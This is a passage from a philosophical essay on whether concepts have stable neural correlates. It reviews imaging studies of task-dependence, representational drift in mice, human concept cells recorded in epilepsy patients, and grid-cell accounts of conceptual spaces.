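But people often use concepts to think about things that are absent. Someone can lie in bed with her eyes shut and plan an apple pie when there are no apples in the house. She is hardly interacting with her environment, as she might be if she were reading a recipe. *Learning How to Represent* (2019) holds, for example, that a full explanation of how someone plans next week's trip must include how she represents possible future situations to herself.

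An enactive theorist can answer that the cook got her concept from past dealings with apples. That is true, and Khalidi would agree, but those dealings are part of the concept's history and don't place the concept outside her tonight. Thompson and Cosmelli count imagining and dreaming among the activities that depend directly on the living body, which would make her planning an activity of the whole organism. But she has no apples with her in bed, so this supports only the body's role in her planning, not the environment's.

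Parthemore best explains how someone can use a concept in the dark, with nothing to act on. He says that concepts let an agent step back from the present moment and see it in the light of past and future ones, and he thinks that people who use concepts consciously use them as representations. But a representation that someone can use without anything to act on is very probably something their brain is doing at the time. The same goes for a volunteer who lies in a scanner and thinks of an apple and then a pear.

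## Does the same concept produce the same brain activity each time?

Suppose that volunteer comes back a week later and thinks of an apple again. If her concept hasn't changed, a neural measure that tracks it should give the same result. The measures researchers have used most often probably would not. Their results vary with the task a person is doing, what she was doing a few minutes earlier and what she has spent years practising.

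### The same words with different questions

Hoenig, Sim and colleagues (2008) reported one of the experiments most often cited on this question in *Conceptual Flexibility in the Human Brain*. They gave people words for natural and man-made objects and asked whether a visual or action-related attribute applied to each object. Activity in visual, motor and motion-related areas depended on the combination of object and question. It was highest when the question was about the kind of attribute less important to the object, such as a tool's appearance rather than its use. Electrical recordings showed the effect as early as 116 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the researchers inferred that it came from retrieving the concept, not from a later process.

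In *Flexibility in embodied lexical‐semantic representations*, van Dam, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) chose words such as "tennis ball" and "boxing glove", for which action and appearance both matter. Motor areas responded more when people attended to the action that goes with the object than when they attended to its colour.

In *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing*, Kuhnke, Kiefer and Hartwigsen (2020) pointed out that Hoenig and colleagues had changed the stimuli along with the task, so either could have caused the difference. To avoid this, they gave 40 people the same 192 German nouns in three tasks. A quarter of the nouns were strongly associated only with sounds, a quarter only with actions, a quarter with both and a quarter with neither. Participants first decided whether each string of letters was a real word. In a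 second session, they judged whether each noun was strongly associated with sounds and, in a separate task, with actions.

Kuhnke and colleagues found that words for noisy things produced extra activity only when people were judging sounds, and words linked to actions did so only when people were judging actions. Some of this activity was in areas that also responded when the same people heard sounds or moved their hands. The researchers had expected regions that combine several senses to behave the same way in every task, but these too responded only to the feature being judged. The task of deciding whether something is a word provides weaker evidence than the others, because someone can tell that "guitar" is a word without thinking much about guitars. But judging sounds and judging actions both require people to think about what the word means, and the activity still differed between them.

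In *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, Zhang and Gallant (2026) compared five men who watched film clips with six other people who drove a virtual taxi around a city they had learned. They estimated how strongly each voxel, a small block of brain tissue that the scanner measures as one unit, responded to different categories of object. The cortex represented vehicles and traffic signs more strongly during driving. However, the two groups also saw different scenes, and Zhang and Gallant call the comparison exploratory. Because it compared different people, the study can't show that one person's response to cars changes between watching and driving.

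### From years of practice to a single glance

Yee and Thompson-Schill (2016), in *Putting concepts into context*, reviewed similar effects on many timescales. Naming pictures of tools activates the left premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, more in right-handed people than in left-handed people, but naming pictures of animals does not. Hoenig and colleagues (2011) found that pictures of musical instruments activated auditory areas more than pictures of other objects did in professional musicians, but not in people without that training. After just three weeks of learning to classify unfamiliar objects while miming actions towards them, people showed early activity in motor regions when they read the objects' names. People who had only pointed at the objects during training did not.

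Other effects last minutes or seconds. Reading "lemon" does not normally make people quicker to respond to "daffodil", which is also yellow, but it can if they have just done an unrelated task that drew their attention to colour. In another experiment, people looked at four pictures for one second and then heard a word. On hearing "Frisbee" they tended to look at a slice of pizza, apparently because a whole pizza is round, but they did not look at glue on hearing "tape". When they had two seconds to look at the pictures, they tended to look at the glue on hearing "tape" but not at the pizza on hearing "Frisbee", as if knowledge of what things are for had replaced knowledge of their shape.

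The differences between people are the easiest to reconcile with a stable correlate. A violinist and someone who has never played may share the concept of a violin but have different conceptions of it, as the cider maker and the four-year-old do with apples. The changes within one person are harder to reconcile, because she presumably learns nothing new about lemons from an unrelated task about colours.

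Even so, the variation follows a pattern. Yee and Thompson-Schill describe an imaging experiment in which people encountered the same words in several contexts. The brain's response to "basket", which appears in many kinds of text, varied more than its response to "asparagus", which appears in few. If researchers can use the way people use a word to predict how much the response to it will vary, they may also be able to predict how the response will differ from one context to the next.

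### Is it still the same concept?

Some researchers conclude that concepts have no fixed part. Lebois, Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou reviewed behavioural and imaging evidence in 2015 and wrote, in a passage that Khalidi quotes, that "concepts have no cores at all, amodal or modal". A modal core would lie in the systems for perceiving, moving or feeling, and an amodal core would be independent of them. Yee and Thompson-Schill think that a concept itself changes slightly each time someone retrieves it. Connell and Lynott went further, saying that nobody can represent the same concept twice.

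These claims support Gershenson less than they seem to, because a neural measure that changes whenever the concept does may be tracking it perfectly. People's descriptions of their concepts also vary. When Barsalou asked people to define concepts such as "bird" twice, two weeks apart, each person's two definitions overlapped by only about 66 per cent. If their brain activity had been identical both times, it would not have reflected whatever made the definitions differ.

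One could instead say that the concept stays the same and only the information that comes to mind varies. Yee and Thompson-Schill accept that this may be consistent with the experiments, but they prefer their own view because it explains learning more simply. That is a reason to favour their view, but it doesn't rule out the alternative. *The Neural Processes Underpinning Flexible Semantic Retrieval in Visual and Auditory Modalities* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes current accounts that combine a store of conceptual knowledge with separate processes that control retrieval. On such accounts, a question about colour could change what a person retrieves without changing the store.

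Yee and Thompson-Schill's model also includes something fairly stable, a network of connections that builds up over many encounters with an object such as a lemon. A dog barking during one encounter leaves almost no trace, while squeezing happens often and becomes part of what the person knows about it. Activation takes different routes through this network depending on the situation. The network changes slowly and the activity quickly, so possessing a concept could have a stable correlate even if activating it did not. But a scanner that measures activity can't record the connections directly.

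### Activity that comes along with a concept

When someone reads "kick", the motor activity in their brain may be part of the concept of kicking or may spread from it. Khalidi takes this problem from the neuroscientists Bradford Mahon and Gregory Hickok, who think brain damage can help solve it. If a patient has lost the use of an area but still has the concept, then what the area contributed was not essential to the concept, even if the area is active in healthy people.

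Some patients with brain damage can no longer identify the colours they see but still know that bananas are typically yellow. Others see colours normally but no longer know which colours objects usually have. Each ability can therefore survive damage to the other, so knowing that bananas are yellow can't just be a matter of repeating the whole process of seeing yellow.

This still allows a more modest view. According to Amsel, Urbach and Kutas (2014), those who ground concepts in perception hold that at least some of the neural resources for perceiving an object also help to represent knowledge of it. Damage can impair one of these abilities without the other if it affects resources they don't share.

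Mahon explains the imaging results by proposing that an amodal concept becomes active first and that activity may then spread to sensory and motor areas, depending on the context. He regards this account as the default, which other theories must refute before they can claim support. Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, objects that rival accounts have existed for decades, so Mahon's has no claim to be the default. Barsalou considers the way representations adapt to their context a hallmark of conceptual processing. Barsalou is right about the burden of proof, but the imaging results fit both accounts.

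Khalidi argues against neural correlates on the grounds that the activity associated with a concept varies and that some of it may only accompany the concept, but the second point partly weakens the first. If activity in motor and visual areas only accompanies a concept, its variation is no reason to think the concept lacks a stable correlate elsewhere. Khalidi answers that there may be no clear line between a concept's own activity and the activity that accompanies it. But then nobody can claim that the concept stayed the same on the grounds that only the accompanying activity changed.

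### A core, a total or a hidden constant

Khalidi considers three ways someone might still find a neural correlate of a concept despite this variation. The simplest is that all the patterns of activity for a concept share a core. He replies that the imaging evidence strongly suggests many concepts have no such core. He quotes Hoenig and colleagues, who observed that no single study had detected all the areas previously linked to object categories, and that some studies had found no effect of category.

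That is only weak evidence that a concept has no common core. Experiments on context usually compare activity for the same words in two tasks, and the subtraction removes whatever the tasks have in common, so a core would disappear from the results even if it existed. Khalidi himself mentions evidence from semantic dementia that points towards a core. The disease gradually destroys people's knowledge of what things are, and it tends to do this item by item and across all the senses. A patient who no longer recognises a camel in a picture is likely to have trouble with the word as well. Khalidi counts this against theories that build concepts out of perception, but it also suggests that different uses of one concept depend on something in common.

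*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) looks for brain responses to concepts that are consistent across formats. The researchers presented 180 concepts as sentences, pictures and word clouds. For each voxel, they correlated the responses to all the concepts between each pair of formats, then averaged the three correlations. A voxel scores highly if, for example, it responds strongly to birds and weakly to art in every format. It can score highly even if it responds more to pictures than to sentences overall, because correlation ignores differences in average response. The researchers used this measure to map regions likely to contain significantly consistent voxels.

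Such a voxel is not a core by itself, because it may respond equally to birds and dozens of other things. The study also varied how people encountered a concept rather than what they had to think about it. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in the response stays constant. The main evidence against that claim comes from concept cells, single human neurons that respond to different pictures of one person or thing and to its name.

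Khalidi's second possibility is that the concept is the whole set of its patterns. He argues that without a core these patterns would be disjoint, and that such a collection would be a poor candidate for what a concept is in the brain. It would be another case of multiple realisation. "Disjoint" overstates the results, since van Dam and colleagues found that the same areas contributed to different degrees, not that separate areas took over. But he is right that a list of patterns would be of limited use. A researcher who had recorded a volunteer thinking about apples in ten tasks could look up those ten patterns, but would have no way to recognise the pattern produced by an eleventh task.

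The remaining possibility is a higher-order invariance, meaning some function of the brain activity that stays constant even when the activity itself varies. The traffic jam has one, because the spacing of the cars identifies it whichever cars are in it. Khalidi called the proposal "just a promissory note" because nobody had found such a function for brain activity. He added that such a constant would not explain why people's answers and behaviour also vary.

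### Different tissue, the same type

In a published exchange with Khalidi, the philosopher Joe McCaffrey argued that Khalidi makes too much of the variation. He objected that different pieces of tissue may belong to the same neural type. Two people might use different cells for the concept of kicking, but the cells might be connected and behave in the same way. He also objected that researchers sometimes wrongly assume that two tasks measure the same thing. If the tasks involve different psychological constructs, we should expect different activity.

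Khalidi replied to the second point that he was not sure what the different constructs could be. Several tasks that involve thinking about kicking share the concept of kicking, but this common element does not seem to show up in the brain. He thought it more reasonable to conclude that the concept does not correspond to a neural kind than to deny that there is a single concept.

But in the same reply he had just distinguished two constructs of this sort. Both children and adults have a prototype that lets them recognise the self-directed movement of living things, and he insists that this prototype is a different psychological kind from the concept of being alive. The same could be true of kicking, with one task drawing on a prototype and another on a theory, as Machery's view suggests.

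Khalidi's reply barely addresses the point about tissue, which matters more for neural correlates. A study of people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, gives that point some support. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* reports that researchers could identify which concept a participant was thinking about at rates above chance, and about as accurately for people with aphasia as for healthy adults. The 500 most stable voxels in each group overlapped only partly. Some aspect of the activity was therefore similar enough to identify concepts in both groups, even though its location was not quite the same.

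McCaffrey also suggested a test of whether brain activity is conceptual at all. Activity that makes up someone's understanding of "kick" should occur when they see a horse kick as well as when they see a person kick, though the two look very different. If activity in different parts of the brain passed this test in two people, an experimenter would have a reason to treat it as one neural type. She would still need to say what made it one type besides its link with kicking. Otherwise, any two neural states that went with the same concept would count as the same type by definition.

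### Neurons whose tuning drifts

In all these experiments the situation changes, so that could always explain the differences in brain activity. Recordings from animals show a more surprising change: neurons alter their tuning, meaning what they respond to most, while the task stays nearly the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a well-known experiment by Driscoll and colleagues with mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost without error. Neurons in the parietal cortex gradually changed which places in the maze they responded to most. A program trained to read the mouse's position from one day's activity did worse and worse on later days.

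Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed drift across four regions at once. Six mice walked round a maze shaped like a figure eight, attached to a robotic microscope that guided them along a set path. The researchers recorded more than 110,000 neurons in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. They divided the maze into 36 stretches and compared the pattern of activity in each stretch between sessions. Between neighbouring sessions the patterns correlated at 0.466 on average. Between the first and last sessions the correlation was only 0.117. A simple curve fitted the decline:

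similarity = 0.505 × *e*^(−*s*/9.51)

where *s* is the number of sessions between the two recordings. With sessions about three and a half days apart, similarity halved roughly every 23 days. Adding a permanent stable component to the curve did not improve the fit, so the patterns seemed to be heading towards no resemblance at all.

The mice's behaviour also changed a little, but it did not change most in the places where the neurons drifted most. When Peters and colleagues removed the part of the decline that behaviour could explain, the drift was only slightly slower. The task was not completely constant either, since the reward moved from the left side to the right after the tenth session. Changes in how animals sample what they perceive may also contribute, judging by the title of the study that describes Driscoll's mice. Drift also varies between neurons. According to *Information theoretic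 measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, some keep their tuning for days while others are much more volatile.

Gershenson's weaker claim depends on results like this. If human neurons drift in the same way when people think of apples, no fixed set of firing rates will track the concept for long. But the result may not extend to human concepts, because the study used mice and a place in a maze is not a concept.

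### What survives the drift

Peters and colleagues found that the drift was consistent with an orthogonal transformation, which means a rotation or a mirror reflection. If the activity for each place in the maze is plotted as a point, with one dimension per neuron, such a transformation moves the points but keeps all the distances between them. When the researchers reduced the activity to three dimensions, the points formed a saddle-shaped surface that matched the layout of the maze.

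Two neurons can illustrate this. Suppose one neuron fires four times a second at the left reward and once a second at the right, while the other does the reverse. Over a month, the neurons swap roles. The two patterns are as far apart as before, but a researcher who relied on her old notes would mistake every left for a right. She couldn't detect the error from that distance alone. She would need a third place nearer to one reward than to the other, which a symmetrical maze might not have.

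A researcher could look for human concepts in the same way, by the distances between their activity patterns instead of by fixed patterns. The pattern for an apple might be entirely different next month but still be closer to the pattern for a pear than to the one for a hammer. This would be a higher-order invariance of the kind that Khalidi called a promissory note. Researchers have now found one for places in a mouse's maze.

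The rest of the brain would also have to be able to read a code that drifts. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) distinguishes many small changes spread across all the cells from abrupt jumps in a few cells at a time. Its calculations show that neurons that adapt as they read the code can stay more accurate when the changes are abrupt, presumably because the cells that haven't jumped can be used to work out what the others now represent. Drift recorded in parietal and visual cortex did not fit the pattern that accumulated small random steps would produce. So a brain could keep up with its own drift, though this does not show that brains do it in this way.

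Preserved distances solve the problem of drift better than the problem of context. After a task about colours, "lemon" makes people quicker to respond to "daffodil", as if the two concepts had moved closer together. A rotation can't bring them closer because it preserves every distance, but a change in Gärdenfors's weights can. In the fruit example, a heavier weight on sweetness changed which prototype was nearer, although neither prototype had moved. Attention to colour might likewise stretch the space along some dimensions and shrink it along others.

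The constant would then be the set of positions before any weighting, and each task would add its own weights. This would also answer Khalidi's complaint that a hidden constant can't explain why people's answers vary, because the same positions with different weights give different answers. A researcher could test the idea by estimating a volunteer's positions from several tasks, then checking whether changing only the weights predicts the volunteer's brain activity for new words in another task. The researcher would have to estimate the new weights from a few of those words and predict the responses to the rest, because weights fitted to all the responses could make almost any set of positions look constant.

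## Do single neurons stand for concepts?

If some neurons responded to one concept in every task, researchers would have less need to look for a hidden constant. Concept cells come close, because each one fires for a particular person, place or thing, whether it is presented in different pictures or by name.

### How to record from a human neuron

Almost all such recordings come from people who need electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. When drugs don't control someone's epilepsy, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures begin. To find it, they implant electrodes for a week or more, choosing the positions only for the patient's treatment. Many go into the medial temporal lobe, which is on the inner side of each half of the brain and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

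In the usual design, nine very fine wires protrude from the tip of each electrode. Eight pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby neurons, and the ninth serves as a reference. Software sorts the spikes by shape, because spikes from one neuron look alike on the same wire. It can't always separate neighbouring neurons, so each "unit" researchers count may be one neuron or a few.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) made these cells famous with *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They showed eight patients about 94 pictures each and noted which ones made a unit fire. In a later session they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made a unit fire. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these were invariant, meaning they fired mainly for different pictures of the same person or thing.

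One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A face and a written name share no visual feature that could explain this. Eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a particular person or object and its name, and for no other name.

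A unit in another patient responded to the Sydney Opera House and its written name, but also to a different building, the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Sydney Opera House, so the unit's activity matched what the patient believed the building was, even when the patient was wrong. The buildings may simply look alike, which would explain the patient's mistake and the unit's response to both buildings, but not its response to the name.

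### The same person in a different story

Brain imaging suggests that activity for a word depends heavily on the task. Concept cells seem much less sensitive to context. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this by having nine patients learn and retell short stories. Each patient learned four stories, two for each of two people or two places, and went through them 10 to 15 times. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, meets the actor Jackie Chan and receives a compliment on a colourful shirt. In another, Chan appears in a different setting.

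Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently depending on the story. Rey and colleagues could test 22 of these units during recall, and none showed an effect of the story.

The learning result is weaker than it looks, because both stories used the same picture of the person, and a neuron that responds to a picture will respond to it in any story. Recall is a better test because the patients told the stories without seeing that picture. But only 16 of the 22 units still distinguished significantly between the two people or places during recall, and a unit that has stopped responding provides little evidence about the effect of context. The researchers also trained a program on the activity of all the neurons they recorded. During recall, it identified the person or place 75 per cent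 of the time but the story only 45 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, varied the question people were asked, whereas many imaging studies vary the story. Sixteen patients saw a question, such as which of two things was bigger or which they had seen most recently in real life, and then two pictures to compare. Each session used five questions and four pictures. The researchers recorded 3,109 neurons and found 597 whose activity depended on the picture. Of these, 73 also fired more or less overall depending on the question. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question, while another fired for a hamburger, but more strongly when the patient had to say which thing they had seen most recently. Only 50 of the 3,109 neurons responded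 to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness.

Bausch and colleagues chose pictures that neurons had responded to in an earlier session, which explains why so many neurons depended on the picture, but not why so few of those also depended on the question. However, the statistical threshold was strict, so smaller effects of the question would not have counted. The share of picture neurons that also depended on the question was higher in the hippocampus, at 21 per cent.

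A separate group of neurons responded to the question. One fired for every picture, but only when the patient had to say which of two things was older. A neuron for biscuits and a neuron for age could together represent a comparison of a biscuit's age without either changing its tuning. Rey and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why imaging finds effects of context in the hippocampus. Each voxel in a scan covers many neurons, so its signal can change because other neurons have started firing, even if the neurons for a particular person are firing as before.

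This also weakens Khalidi's case, based largely on imaging, that many concepts have no common core in the brain. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, point out that neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. A scanner would average their activity and miss a core made of a few scattered cells.

### Recall and sleep

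Concept cells also fire when the person or thing is absent. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients who learned a story one evening and retold it that night and the next morning. The researchers had built each story from up to twelve pictures that made the patient's neurons fire. Of the 314 units that responded to a single picture, only 86 (27 per cent) also responded to the written name of what it showed. The proportion was 43 per cent in the amygdala, 32 per cent in the hippocampus and 12 per cent in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area.

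When patients tried to recall the next item in the story, the concept cells for that item in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more during the five seconds before its picture appeared. Nothing on the screen showed the answer, so the activity must have come from the patients' memory. Cases like this are the hardest for an account that locates concepts in an organism's interactions with its surroundings.

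Niediek and colleagues' example cells still responded to the same pictures almost 24 hours after the first session, a short time compared with the weeks over which neurons' responses drifted in mice. Because surgeons usually remove the electrodes after seven to ten days, these experiments can't show whether a cell that fires for Halle Berry today will still do so next year.

The cells also fired together during slow-wave sleep, when the patients were presumably not thinking about the story. In the hippocampus, concept cells averaged 1.97 spikes a second in slow-wave sleep and 2.28 when the patients were awake, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their firing is therefore probably not enough for someone to be using a concept. A correlate that met Chalmers's definition would have to include something else, perhaps whatever lets an awake brain use the signal.

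### Do some cells respond only to appearance?

Most of the selective units in the sleep study did not respond to a name, so they may have been responding to how something looked. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, argue that many neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to appearance in this way. They showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. They gave the same photographs to a face-recognition network and used its output to make a map in which similar faces were close together.

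Of the 1,577 neurons active enough to analyse, 155 distinguished between celebrities, and 102 of these responded to more than one. For 42 of the 102, all the celebrities who made the neuron fire were in a single region of the map. Cao and colleagues call neurons tuned to such a region feature neurons. They then showed patients photographs of strangers. For 26 feature neurons, some of the strangers' faces fell inside the neuron's region, and on average these faces produced slightly more activity than faces outside it.

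Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that many of the responses could be false positives, since each photograph appeared only once and the criterion for a response was lenient. They also consider the regions' shapes arbitrary, and note that many faces inside the regions produced weak responses while many outside produced strong ones. They think the reported delay of 438 milliseconds is too long for visual perception, and that the neurons may be responding to what patients know about the celebrities.

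The worry about false positives is reasonable. About 5 per cent of neurons, or 79 of the 1,577, would pass Cao and colleagues' first statistical test by chance, although a further criterion should have removed some of these. But each celebrity appeared in ten photographs, so the evidence about each person came from more than one trial. The argument about delay is mistaken, because the 438-millisecond delay was for neurons that responded to one celebrity, and feature neurons that responded to several took 264 milliseconds. Knowledge about celebrities also can't easily explain responses to strangers or computer-generated faces. Cao and colleagues found 61 feature neurons among 658 for such faces in another experiment.

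The two sides are partly describing different cells. Cao and colleagues classified 62 of the neurons that responded to several celebrities. Visual similarity alone explained the responses of 16, conceptual association alone explained 6, both contributed in 21, and neither explained the other 19. Facial features can't explain why a unit fires for the words "Halle Berry", but researchers who have tested a cell only with pictures can't assume that it responds to a concept.

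### What one cell leaves out

Even a cell that responds to a name may not stand for just one person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name, but also for Dolph Lundgren. It did not fire for Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They infer that the patient had learned to associate the two men, and that the cell did not stand for the category of *Rocky* characters. Another cell fired for aeroplanes and for Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. Such links can form within hours, after a patient sees two pictures together.

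A researcher who recorded only the first cell could not tell whether the patient was thinking of Mr. T or Lundgren. If other cells fired for just one of the two, the combination of active cells would show which. Arruda and Quian Quiroga therefore hold that a group of cells represents each person, and that the groups for associated people partly overlap.

Nobody knows how many things a given cell responds to, because patients have time to see only about a hundred pictures. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and a cell responds to one in every hundred. It would fire for about 100 of them, but the researchers would probably find just one and name the cell after it. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that their results implied single neurons "coding uniquely" for one thing, and thought each cell might well represent more than they had found. Conversely, Niediek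 and colleagues note that units that seemed unresponsive might have been concept cells for things the patients weren't shown.

### An index without the contents

Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe concept cells as "pointers" to details that the brain stores elsewhere, in the cortex. Similarly, a shelf mark in a library catalogue identifies a book and helps a reader find it, but contains none of the text. On their view, a cell that fires for Jennifer Aniston helps to link her with other things in a memory, such as the café where someone met her, but does not record that she is a woman or an actress.

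The best-known evidence that the contents of concepts are stored outside the medial temporal lobe comes from a patient called H.M. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons removed tissue from this region on both sides of his brain, before anyone knew what the region did. He could no longer form new memories, and he lost some recent ones. But according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga's summary, he did about as well as healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge. He didn't know where his birthday party had been or who came, but he knew that he had once had one, so he evidently still had the concept of a birthday party.

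No one had recorded concept cells at the time, so we can't say which ones H.M. lost. But his case is good evidence that people can keep and use many concepts after losing much of the region where researchers usually find these cells. That makes it hard to believe that the cells contain the concepts, though they could still be correlates in healthy people, since Chalmers does not require a correlate to be necessary.

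Researchers later attributed some subtle problems with H.M.'s general knowledge to damage that reached the anterior temporal lobe, the front part of the same lobe. Semantic dementia affects this area, and briefly disrupting the area with magnetic pulses makes healthy people worse at tasks that depend on meaning. The anterior temporal lobe is therefore a better candidate for where the brain combines what someone knows about an apple.

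There may also be concept cells at the front tip of the temporal lobe. Dornier, Reddy and colleagues recorded 1,146 neurons in 27 patients and report in *Concept cells in the temporal pole and the posterior cingulate cortex* that they found such cells there, which responded sooner than those in the medial temporal lobe. An abstract of the work for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2026) proposes that these neurons are the basis of semantic knowledge. Their early response is weak evidence for that, since cells that only pass a signal on to the hippocampus would also respond early.

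Concept cells refute Gershenson's stronger claim that nothing in the brain correlates reliably with a concept. Some cells respond to the same person in photographs, a drawing and a written name, and similar cells keep responding across different stories and become active during recall. His weaker claim, that there is no simple match, is partly right. A cell's position gives little clue to what it responds to, so researchers have to search again in every patient. Someone who looked at the Jennifer Aniston cell without having shown the patient any pictures would see an ordinary neuron. Dummett argued that something must explain what makes an inner item stand for apples, and the same is true of a cell. Its connections to the rest of the brain, and the experiences that formed them, are presumably a large part of the explanation.

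### From Halle Berry to apples

Recognising Halle Berry in different clothes is not quite the same as having a concept of a kind of thing. Every photograph of her shows one woman, whereas the concept of an apple covers many separate objects, including some that nobody has seen. Of the 51 invariant units in the 2005 study, 38 responded to particular people, 6 to landmarks, and only 7 to kinds of thing, such as spiders, seals, horses and certain foods.

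Later experiments add only limited evidence that single neurons stand for concepts. Bausch and colleagues recorded a neuron that fired for a biscuit, but they used the same picture each time, so we don't know whether it would have fired for other biscuits. A convincing apple neuron would have to respond to red apples, green apples, a sliced apple and the word "apple", but not to a tomato. Researchers reported neurons for broad categories such as faces, houses and animals as early as 2000, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025). But appearance may explain many of these. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* uses recordings of 3,173 neurons to extend the idea of feature neurons to objects in general, and attributes the neurons' preference for categories to the regions of a visual space they respond to.

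Results for ordinary words are very different from those for photographs of celebrities. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings of 498 neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of spoken stories. Each neuron responded to many unrelated words. The researchers also sorted words into 13 groups based on which neurons the words activated together, and in only one group were the words closer in meaning than expected by chance. The neurons' tuning changed from one story to another in all 15 patients, but the pattern of similarities between words stayed much the same.

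This seems to contradict Rey and colleagues, who found almost no effect of context. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose what to test. Rey and colleagues searched for neurons that responded strongly to a familiar person or place, then tested two such items at a time. Yan and Hayden's team analysed responses to thousands of words not chosen to suit any neuron. Few of those words would have named a concept cell's preferred person, so the sample could have included such cells without anyone noticing. The team also simulated a population made up entirely of concept cells, which failed to reproduce the similarities between words. That is good evidence against a code with a separate cell for every word, but it does not rule out concept cells.

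The same group found a similar pattern in four people who spoke English and Spanish. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, most hippocampal neurons responded differently in the two languages, but words such as "cat" and "dog" kept similar positions relative to each other. A few neurons responded alike to translations, such as "earth" and "tierra", but the shared pattern remained when the researchers excluded these neurons. The lead author, Xinyuan Yan, concluded that "bilingual meaning is an emergent property of neural populations". Gershenson also called concepts emergent, but he took this as a reason to expect no correlate, whereas Yan's team found the emergent property by recording neurons. Both of the team's experiments used words, so they don't show whether the pattern for "dog" would also appear when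 a patient saw a dog.

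## Does the brain contain maps of conceptual spaces?

The stable similarities that Yan and Hayden found between words suggest that the brain may arrange concepts as a map arranges places, even if no fixed set of neurons corresponds to any one concept. Two maps of Europe may differ in colour and scale, but both show Paris nearer to Brussels than to Rome.

The best-understood maps in the brain are of places. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular grid across the floor. Researchers have found grid cells in rodents, bats and monkeys, and a few recordings from surgical patients suggest people have them too.

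*Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* (Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains how place cells and grid cells differ when an animal enters a new room. Two place cells that fired in neighbouring spots in the old room may fire far apart in the new one. Researchers can't predict where a given grid cell will fire in the new room from where it fired in the old one, but grid cells with the same spacing shift and rotate together, so those that fired in neighbouring spots still do.

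### From rooms to concepts

In *Navigating cognition* (2018), Bellmund, Gärdenfors and colleagues proposed that the brain maps conceptual spaces with the same system it uses for physical space. A press release from Lund University gives the example of describing birds by their size, neck length and leg length. Each bird is a point in a three-dimensional space, and place cells could represent that point as they represent a spot in a room. By 2024, Gärdenfors believed that experiments suggested grid cells work as a "universal coordinate system" for many conceptual spaces.

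Gershenson used Gärdenfors's theory to support his case for studying concepts at a level above neurons. Sixteen years later, Gärdenfors helped propose a neural basis for the theory, which is consistent with his view of the levels as perspectives on one system. But the same geometry might describe both the concepts and the activity of the cells, so Gershenson can't treat a separate level as a reason to expect no neural correlate.

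Mok and Love (2019) propose a rival account in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, arguing that these cells emerge from a general learning system that also forms concepts. They expect attention to warp an abstract space, for example by shrinking a dimension that doesn't matter to the task, so the map of that space need not resemble the map of a room. The two accounts differ on how far concepts share the geometry of physical space, but under both, the brain should represent relations between concepts.

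### A signal that repeats every 60 degrees

A scanner can't detect single grid cells, so in 2010 Christian Doeller and colleagues introduced an indirect test. Neighbouring grid cells share an orientation, and the lines of their triangular pattern run in six directions, 60 degrees apart. If activity depends on whether a person is moving along one of these lines or between two of them, it should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes round a full circle. Researchers estimate the orientation, *φ*₀, from part of the data. They then check whether activity in the rest follows

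cos[6(*φ* − *φ*₀)]

where *φ* is the direction of movement. If the orientation is 10°, this equals 1 for movement at 10°, 70° or 130°, and −1 for movement at 40° or 100°. Researchers usually test for patterns that repeat five or seven times as well, which grid cells should not produce.

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens applied the test to a conceptual space in 2016. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes their procedure. Volunteers learned to pair certain bird shapes with Christmas symbols. The birds differed in neck and leg length, so a bird that changed shape moved through a two-dimensional space, in a direction set by how fast each length changed. In the scanner, the volunteers watched a bird change for one second and imagined the change continuing for four more. They then chose the symbol associated with the shape it would have reached.

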